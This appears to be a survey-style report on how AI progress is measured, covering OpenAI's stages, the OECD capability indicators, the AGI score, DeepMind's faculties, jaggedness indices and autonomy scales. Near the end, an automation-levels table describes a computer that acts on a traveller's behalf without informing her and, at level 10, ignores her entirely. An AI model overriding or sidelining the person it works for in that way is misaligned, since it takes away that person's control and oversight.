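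One reply is that organisations consist of ordinary people, so an AI could match one by doing the work of many ordinary people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform existing organisations. A system that did the work of a ten-person accounting firm would be at stage 5 but nowhere near Bostrom's standard. This reply works only because "organization" can mean almost anything from a corner shop to a national government, so it answers the objection by conceding that the top stage is extremely vague.

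Axios criticized the scale as vague within days of Bloomberg's report, warning that AI companies might be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another". In OpenAI's defence, a rough scale can help a company explain its plans to staff, and OpenAI called this one a work in progress. That defence was reasonable in July 2024 but is much weaker after two years in which the company seems to have added no tests.

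### How long each step took

People usually date stage 1 to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The dates for later stages depend on what "reached" means. In the table, "first demonstration" means OpenAI's first strong public example that fits the description of the stage in its document. "Reliable use" means people can depend on the system for ordinary work of that kind, which is a matter of judgement.

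| Step | First demonstration | Reliable use |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 to 2 | 21 months, to the o1 preview in September 2024 | About 28 months, to the release of o3 in April 2025 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 4 months, to Operator in January 2025 | At least 19 months, since agents were still unreliable in November 2026 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | About 16 months, to the unit-distance disproof in May 2026 | Unknown |

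The choice of o3 for reliable use is generous. OpenAI announced this stronger reasoning model on 20 December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Fortune (2024) took the model as a sign that AI progress had not hit a limit. Given Hassabis's February 2026 complaint about jaggedness, one could argue that stage 2 arrived much later or hasn't fully arrived.

The timing of stage 4 depends just as much on the choice of example. Using Schmitt's December 2025 report would shorten the gap between stages 3 and 4 to about 11 months, while using the Navier–Stokes proof would lengthen it to more than 19 months.

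Under Bloomberg's version of stage 3, OpenAI may have reached stage 4 before stage 3. If its agents first worked for several days in the Navier–Stokes run of September 2026, stage 3 came two years after stage 2 and four months after stage 4. An earlier run of that length would narrow or close the gap.

Altman predicted that stage 3 would follow "relatively quickly". He was right about first demonstrations, which took four months, compared with 21 for the previous step. Whether he was right about reliable use is not yet known. If agents become dependable by the summer of 2027, the step to reliable agents will have taken about as long as the one from chatbots to reasoners.

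## The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, with five levels for each. Unlike Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which sell models that their own scales would rate, the OECD sells no models. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* describes the indicators as groundwork for a set of AI tests comparable to PISA.

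### Nine abilities and five levels

Three of the nine scales deal with the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (combining perception, movement and planning to act independently). The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition with critical thinking, and knowledge with learning and memory. The experts also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version and put in a separate technical report.

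The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the project used abilities rather than tasks, the unit economists usually use to study automation. A modern economy has thousands of different work tasks, and most of them need several abilities at once, whereas the list of basic abilities is short. Human abilities also change slowly, so they give the scales a stable endpoint while AI improves.

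Level 1 covers things AI mastered long ago, such as finding web pages. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each level in between requires AI to do something new, rather than just score higher on the same test. On the OECD's manipulation scale, for example, a level 1 robot can take cereal boxes from known positions and put them into cases. At level 2 it can pick up toy blocks from a table and put them in a container, at level 3 it can set the table for a meal, and at level 4 it can unload a dishwasher. A level 5 robot can help a person get dressed.

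The experts who built the scales put what AI could already do on the lower levels and what it still couldn't do on the upper ones. This made middle ratings very likely, and all nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges that this clustering is an indirect result of the scales' design. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is halfway to human ability.

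### Who made the ratings, and from what evidence

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked with the OECD on the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. Ideally, each scale would have had a formal test that both people and AI could take. Many abilities have no such test, so the experts used the available benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

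The evidence was strongest for vision. According to the OECD, three researchers sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600. About half performed at level 2, only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5. The researchers also rated 32 component skills, using the published literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. In both exercises, level 3 appeared to be the highest level with robust performance.

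Other scales rested on much less evidence. The manipulation scale drew on 11 benchmark tasks, and its author found no benchmarks that fully covered levels 4 and 5. The creativity scale relied on examples because there was no comprehensive benchmark. The main evidence for the knowledge, learning and memory scale was what the design of AI systems allows them to store, retrieve and learn, a kind of evidence that Levels of AGI rules out.

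Each rating is for the best AI of any kind, including robots and older programs that follow explicit rules. The OECD's overview says a system must show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably" to reach it, but doesn't define "most". The methodology chapter is stricter and requires AI at a given level to be able to reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. Individual systems may still lack some aspects, because the rating is for the field as a whole.

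### The language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the OECD's language scale. It combines six dimensions: meaning, forms of communication such as speech and text, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning.

A level 1 system matches keywords. It works with text in one language, has no world knowledge and follows rules that people wrote. The sample task is keyword-based web search. Such a system could find the review when the manager searches for "lift", but might file it under praise because of the word "lovely".

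At level 2, a system produces grammatical language, has basic problem-solving skills and draws its knowledge from a single collection of texts. It handles two forms of communication, in the languages with the most available data. The sample task is parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The system could tell that "if" introduces a condition without realising that the speaker is being sarcastic. Graham and colleagues place Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of this level.

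Level 3 requires a system to reliably get meanings right, using several collections of texts and some logical and social reasoning. The system supports a variety of languages, and its developers improve it through further training. The sample tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories. The system would put the review in the category of complaints about noise.

A level 4 system interprets language in context and has knowledge on the scale of the web. It covers every form of communication and a wide range of languages, including some with little available data. Its sample task is a dialogue with a guest. If the guest had asked for a quiet room when booking, the system would make the connection and apologise for the mistake.

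At level 5, a system also captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically and has up-to-date world knowledge. It can learn any language from a small amount of data and keeps learning without separate rounds of training. Sample tasks include describing videos and reasoning about real-life situations. The hotel's system could reply in the guest's dry tone and mention that engineers had repaired the lift that morning.

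The experts placed leading language models of 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, at the bottom of level 3. These models had broad knowledge and worked in many languages, but according to the OECD they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The experts judged that the models met most of the other conditions for level 3. If a system had to meet every condition, poor reasoning alone could have kept them at level 2.

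The weakness in learning seems to matter only above Level 3, because that level just requires a model to improve when its developers train it further, which the OECD says language models do very well.

### The other eight ratings

The table gives the ratings for November 2024, the systems the experts cited, and some of what AI would need to reach the next level.

| Ability | Rating | Systems cited | Needed for the next level |
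|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Reading body language and working out people's intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs | Reliably solving problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program | Refining work until it suits the occasion, such as a wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading language models | Evaluating its own knowledge and making sense of unfamiliar information |
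| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and in how objects look |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Working in moderately cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Carrying out tasks with several steps and working reliably with people |

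No single system had all these ratings. The level 3 rating for creativity was based on AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The level 2 rating for problem solving was based on rule-based programs, and the OECD's launch post puts language models at level 1 because they were brittle and hallucinated. Readers may mistake the creativity rating for a rating of chatbots, though AlphaZero can't produce text. Levels of AGI avoids this confusion by rating narrow and general systems separately.

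### What has changed since November 2024

The ratings were seven months old when the OECD published them. The experts had considered the preview of OpenAI's o1 but found it too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for the next edition, which the OECD promised for early 2026 in its launch post.

The OECD appears to have missed that date. In June 2026 it announced a new way to compare AI with the demands of different jobs on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, but no new ratings. In July, its page for the original report still placed current AI between levels 2 and 3.

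Reasoning models have since spread widely. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, experts behind the International AI Safety Report write that these models were new and their implications uncertain when the 2025 report came out, but that millions of people were using them every day by its first update.

This puts the problem-solving rating in doubt, though the new mathematics of 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems. The OECD's scale rises with the amount of common sense a system needs to turn a messy situation into a clear problem. A question already stated in mathematical terms belongs at level 1 or 2, however hard it is, so even the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show that AI has reached level 3. Consistent success on problems stated in everyday language would be better evidence. Hassabis's complaint in February 2026 about reworded sums points to the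 same brittleness that worried the experts in 2024.

The mathematics matters more for creativity. The OECD gave language models the lower rating because, it said, they couldn't produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. That is hard to maintain now that mathematicians have built on a model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture. The overall rating of 3 could still be right, because level 4 is about adapting work to its context, and a new proof isn't evidence that a model can do that.

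The language and metacognition ratings also need another look. Poor reasoning was one of the main reasons the OECD placed language models at the bottom of level 3 in language, and their most visible improvement since then has been in reasoning. The OECD had already said it would review the agents of 2025 for metacognition in its next edition. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra asks for missing details would also be relevant to this rating, if confirmed.

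The case for changing the rating for knowledge, learning and memory is weaker. Level 4 requires a system to keep learning from its experience, and Hassabis still complained in 2026 that developers release models "frozen".

### What expert judgement can and can't do

Expert judgement was the only practical way to cover all nine abilities. A scale based only on good benchmarks would have left out most of social interaction and creativity, and readers might have taken strong results in mathematics and coding as a measure of AI overall. Benchmark scores also need interpretation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an average score depends on the benchmark as well as the system, so it doesn't show what the system can do on other tasks. The language experts had to allow for this because organisers sometimes make a test harder as AI improves,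 so the same test can then correspond to a different level.

Expert ratings are hard to reproduce, however, because another group could read the same evidence and reach a different result. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings, and its own chapters differ on metacognition. The chapter on that scale puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, while the overview puts the most advanced language models at level 2.

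The sample tasks don't settle such disagreements. On the OECD's vision scale, navigation by self-driving cars is a level 3 task, but self-driving cars "interacting with dynamic traffic" are an example of level 5. By the time the experts finished their ratings, Waymo had been carrying the public through traffic without drivers for four years. One level 5 example for metacognition is finding a file whose name relates to an eclipse and emailing it to a man called Jason. Many office workers would consider that routine, but the level's description calls for complex trade-offs between long-term goals.

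The OECD also says that the scales compare AI with average people in some places and experts in others. At level 5, a vision system only has to see as well as a person, but a creative system has to match world-class artists and inventors. Level 5 on the language scale requires learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which nobody can do. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but no human would meet that benchmark as written.

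The OECD prefers this benchmark to Google DeepMind's top level, which requires a system to outperform everyone. It considers that standard abstract and hard to measure in practice. The OECD's own descriptions are easier to picture, but someone still has to judge whether a kitchen is "moderately cluttered" and whether a robot copes with it reliably.

The OECD also acknowledges that its scales treat made-up facts inconsistently. Its experts expected AI to overcome this problem at level 5 on the knowledge and language scales, but placed critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to align the scales. If it moves the requirement to overcome made-up facts from level 5 to level 4 on the language scale, level 5 will be easier to reach and level 4 harder. A rating could then change between editions even if AI hadn't. For now there is only one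 set of ratings, so the indicators can't show how fast AI moves between levels.

The OECD intended to start a monthly survey of experts in 2026 and to begin developing new tests in 2027, and it has opened a website where researchers can submit benchmarks. Putting the same questions to the same experts every few months would show how their views change and how much they disagree. New tests would be most useful at the upper levels, where the experts had the least evidence.

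### From ratings to jobs

The OECD wants governments to use the ratings in planning for work and education. In a working paper, the OECD (2026) compared the indicators with the requirements of different occupations. The smaller the gap between what AI can do and what a job requires, the more exposed the job is to AI. Office and administrative work had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD emphasises that this is not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

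Calculating a total gap requires deciding how much one level in language counts relative to one level in manipulation. Stevens's objection to averaging ordinal scales applies, because nobody has shown that the levels are equally far apart. The age of the ratings also matters, because the OECD intends the measure to inform thinking about the next five to ten years. If the measure uses the November 2024 ratings, it may overstate the gap for jobs that depend on reasoning, but it may be more accurate for jobs that depend on learning from experience.

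## Scoring AI against human cognitive abilities

The OECD drew up its own list of nine abilities. Two other projects based their lists on psychologists' research into the human mind. Both give an AI system a profile, with a separate score for each ability, instead of a single level. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published the first in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published the second in March 2026.

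### Ten components worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper turns this definition into a score using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which almost all major intelligence tests for individuals now follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

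The AGI score has ten components, each worth 10%, which are based on the broad abilities and leave out physical skills. A system that masters all ten scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

| Component | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 | 4 |
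| Mathematics | Work out the odds of rolling a six with several dice | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 | 0 |
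| Vision | Spot the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. The two new working-memory points also came from tasks that involve images or combine senses. So 12 of the 30 points reflect new kinds of input and output rather than improvement at things GPT-4 could already do.

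Some of the gaps were surprisingly basic. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Both models could produce ideas quickly, but neither earned any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A typical test is to ask the model to summarize the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. People often work around the problem by putting the whole history of a project in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) each time. This is expensive, and it stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated material.

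Mathematics had reached full marks by 2025, so the new proofs of 2026 can't raise its score. The definition concerns what educated individuals can do, so the score can't register progress beyond that level. It also doesn't measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to attack power grids, or to carry out all of AI research by itself, could arrive before AGI.

The fixed list of components is an advantage over Levels of AGI, which leaves the choice of tasks to whoever applies it. Aguilera Briones credits the psychometric approach with setting its ten domains in advance, so a developer can't drop the ones where its model does badly. Aguilera Briones also finds the definition ambiguous about whether it is enough for an AI to perform when prompted. For example, an assistant might recall a dentist's appointment whenever its user asks, but never mention it on the day.

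Hendrycks and colleagues also provide no official test. They describe the tasks, give examples and leave people to grade systems with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train systems to the test, but two careful graders could give the same system different total scores.

### From 57% to a date

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months later. The score rose 30 points in that time, or just over one point a month. At the same rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

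Hendrycks and colleagues don't make this forecast. They said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Two scores aren't enough to test the assumption that the score rises in a straight line, because a straight line passes through any two points. Many other curves also fit the published scores exactly. If the score grows by a constant percentage each month, it reaches 100% in about June 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 100%, it passes 90% in spring 2029 and 99% in late 2033, but never reaches 100%.

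The straight-line projection also doesn't account for which components gained the points. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained, but together they can gain only one more. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained none, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. If each component kept improving at its own past rate, working memory would not reach full marks until late 2032, and the total would stop at 77%.

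That isn't a sensible forecast either, because a score that has never changed gives no rate to extrapolate. Hearing rose from zero in 2023 to six points two and a half years later. Memory storage could rise just as suddenly if a developer builds a module that keeps adjusting the model in response to experience, which is one solution Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. It could also stay at zero for years.

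The projected date also depends on how the components are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51% and the straight line would reach 100% in early 2030. If mathematics counted for 20% instead, GPT-5 would score 62% and the line would reach 100% in May 2028. Changing one weight therefore moves the date by up to 20 months, even though the two models' abilities stay the same.

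Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues were still using GPT-5's scores in September 2026, in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They put GPT-5 at 47% on the components closest to reasoning in new situations and 66% on those closest to acquired knowledge, but cautioned that this was not a validated comparison with human intelligence.

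GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that AI models could earn the reasoning points they still lack, since Hendrycks and colleagues count similar puzzles as tests of reasoning. Gains in memory storage are more doubtful, given Hassabis's complaint that models stop learning after training.

### What an average hides

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the components. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage earns nine points for its speed, yet it's hard to call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

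Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but calculates it differently. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%. Its geometric mean, the square root of 90 times 10, is 30%. Its harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, is 18%. A system that scores 50% on both abilities gets 50% on all three measures.

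These averages belong to one family, given by ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) for scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent *p*. The result is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as *p* approaches 0. A lower *p* gives low scores more weight. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, getting 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

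On this measure, the score more than tripled with GPT-5 instead of roughly doubling, but it is much further from 100%. A straight line through Fourati's two scores reaches 100% in 2036 instead of 2029.

The idea that strength in one area can't make up for total failure in another is sound, but the 24% is less reliable than it looks. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A number a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would give about 32%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because GPT-5's scores on an easier set of puzzles would not have been close to 24%.

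The measure does show how much a single weakness can affect the apparent pace of progress. Fourati simulated a version of GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage instead of zero, with its other scores unchanged. Its ordinary average rose by only three points, but its geometric mean rose from 16% to about 54%, so the same improvement could look small or large depending on which average is used.

Fourati also applied the method to four later models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those benchmarks aren't the ten components, so the results can't extend the series that began with GPT-4.

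### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), criticises earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is fair, because the AGI score's 100% mark describes an ideal adult who has mastered every component, not the measured results of any group. Many well-educated people would presumably fall short of it.

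DeepMind's framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition and attention have no component of their own in the AGI score. Speed does, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they would instead measure it separately for every faculty. The AGI score also gives three of its ten components to memory, so the choice of components affects the total even before anyone assigns weights.

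The first step in applying the framework is to give a system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning the testers keep them private so developers can't train their models on them. An independent body should check the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues want each percentile to have a margin of uncertainty, partly because an AI can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

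They would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the sample the same tools. They acknowledge that allowing tools can change what a test measures. For example, if an AI can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

Burnell and colleagues also accept any method of remembering, as long as the system keeps track of information over time. An assistant that reliably looks up its own notes on yesterday's conversation could therefore earn credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, treat external search as a workaround that hides a missing ability. Current models score zero on the memory component that is central to the AGI score's criticism of them, but the same models might score above zero under DeepMind's rules.

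The paper contains no results for real systems. It shows three hypothetical profiles, one with clear weaknesses, one above the human median on every faculty and one that outperforms the whole human sample. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academic researchers on new benchmarks.

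### Three comparison groups

Google DeepMind's two scales compare AI with different people, and the AGI score uses a third standard.

| Scale | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the relevant skill | A level based on percentiles |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult who has mastered all ten components | Percentage of full marks |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | A percentile for each faculty |

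For an everyday ability such as remembering a shopping list, the two groups of people that DeepMind's frameworks compare AI against are nearly the same, because almost everyone has the skill. The groups differ most on specialist knowledge, which the newer framework counts as part of memory. A model might score higher on a medical test than 99% of adults who finished secondary school but lower than the median doctor, which would put it below Competent at medicine on the older scale. A score at the 90th percentile in the newer framework therefore doesn't imply an Expert rating on the older one.

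Burnell and colleagues chose their sample to capture both the full range of human ability and the knowledge people usually acquire through schooling. That sample makes sense for testing basic faculties, but the older baseline is more useful for deciding whether an AI can do a doctor's job. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the work a system will do.

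Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system that fails this test may therefore still have a better profile than most people.

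One reason to ask more of an AI than of a person, though, is that copies of a model all share the same weaknesses, so they can't cover for one another the way different people can.

### Measuring a jagged profile

A profile is jagged when a system does very well on some abilities and badly on others that people find no harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems still excel at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. An average score can hide this unevenness. GPT-5's average is between 40% and 60% of the marks available, but none of its ten component scores falls in that range, and they vary from 0% to 100%.

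Jaggedness also makes AI harder to use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. A model that is right most of the time can still be hard to rely on if users can't tell where it will fail.

Human tests work partly because people's abilities tend to be correlated, so a few tasks reveal a good deal about the rest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human testing, which already defines it. Using human tests doesn't fully solve this problem, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be in a machine, so full marks in mathematics would be a poor guide to GPT-5's memory.

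Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. (Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not Sam Altman of OpenAI.) For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, at 3 for example, to limit the effect of any one extreme score. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything gets zero.

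The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, who solved 6.24 of its 15 problems on average. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Distance from human average | ARC-AGI-1 | Distance from human average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
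| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The distances are in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in about the top 3% of contestants in mathematics but the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both and was less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tests can't show whether AI in general is becoming smoother. The mathematics contest also limits the comparison, because a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached that score, so further progress in mathematics could barely raise it, while puzzle scores still had room to rise. A harder contest might have shown the gap closing more slowly or even widening.

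The two human baselines differ as well. If Morris and colleagues had compared the models with ordinary adults in mathematics, both models would probably have reached the cap of 3. Their jaggedness would then rise to about 2.0 and 1.3.

By contrast, the AGI score's components became more uneven. Their standard deviation rose from about 27 percentage points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, because some components reached full marks while memory storage stayed at zero. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the AGI score uses percentages of full marks rather than distances from a human average. But they do show that AI can become less jagged on one set of tasks while becoming more jagged on another.

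Jaggedness also makes a system's level depend on how levels are defined. Morris and colleagues describe a level of AGI as a minimum that all of a system's abilities meet and some exceed. Levels of AGI, which has the same first author, instead rates a system by what it can do on most tasks. The upgraded ten-task assistant is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it would be only an Emerging AGI if its level were the minimum.

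A system's weakest abilities are the better guide to whether it can work alone on a wide range of tasks, since one missing ability can stop it. They are a poor guide to the effects of its strongest abilities. Morris and colleagues argue that a system with strong enough abilities in some areas could transform parts of society long before its weakest abilities reach a human level. A model that is excellent at coding could speed up AI research even if it had few new ideas of its own, because much of that research is engineering.

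They also expect jagged systems to work alongside people, who can fill the gaps, and smoother systems to replace people more abruptly once those systems are cheap enough. No data supports this hypothesis yet. They allow that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

However, removing one weakness may not raise the lowest score much. If GPT-5's score for memory storage went from zero to 100%, its average would rise to 67%, but its lowest score would rise only to 30%, for speed.

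## Autonomy levels for AI agents, and how far the driving comparison holds

An AI with weaknesses can still do useful work if a person compensates for them. Engineers were dividing jobs between people and computers this way decades before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so designers had to decide how much of each job to give the computer.

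The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for rating the risk of a company's own AI agents. Its history of autonomy scales runs from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, through the driving levels, to the scales people now use for agents.

### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known wording of the list is a later one by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) reproduces a version of it. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

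| Level | What the computer does | After an airline cancels a traveller's flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She finds and books another flight herself |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | It lists every flight with a free seat |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 18:40 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It books the 18:40 once she says yes |
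| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It books the 18:40 in ten minutes unless she says no |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books the flight and sends her the details |
| 8 | Informs her only if she asks | It books the flight and waits for her to ask |
| 9 | Informs her only if it decides to | It books the flight and tells her if it rates the change as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books the flight whatever she says |

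Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the traveller doesn't respond. If she is asleep, the computer doesn't buy the ticket at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she finds out afterwards.

VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* recommends this scale for agents that work alongside people, because most such agents will suggest actions, wait for approval or allow time for a veto. But the scale describes a single decision, and an agent that plans a trip makes hundreds. It might search for hotels without telling anyone and still ask before paying for one. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

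Sheridan didn't think a scale settled which level to use. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan later listed choosing appropriate levels among ten unsolved problems for people who supervise automated military systems.

### Five roles for the user

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers rate an agent's autonomy by how well it performs tasks, by its own role or by its user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rates it by the user's role and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the request, and may be another AI.

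"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes figures all day unsupervised. An agent that can browse the web, write documents and run code has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one agent and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level.

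| Level and user's role | How the work goes | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports | Control everything |
| 2, collaborator | They share a plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
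| 4, approver | The agent chooses its own data and stops only for things like passwords and sign-off | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because the agent does most of the work at both, but they differ in what the agent asks the user. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from it. A level 4 agent has already chosen a short document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

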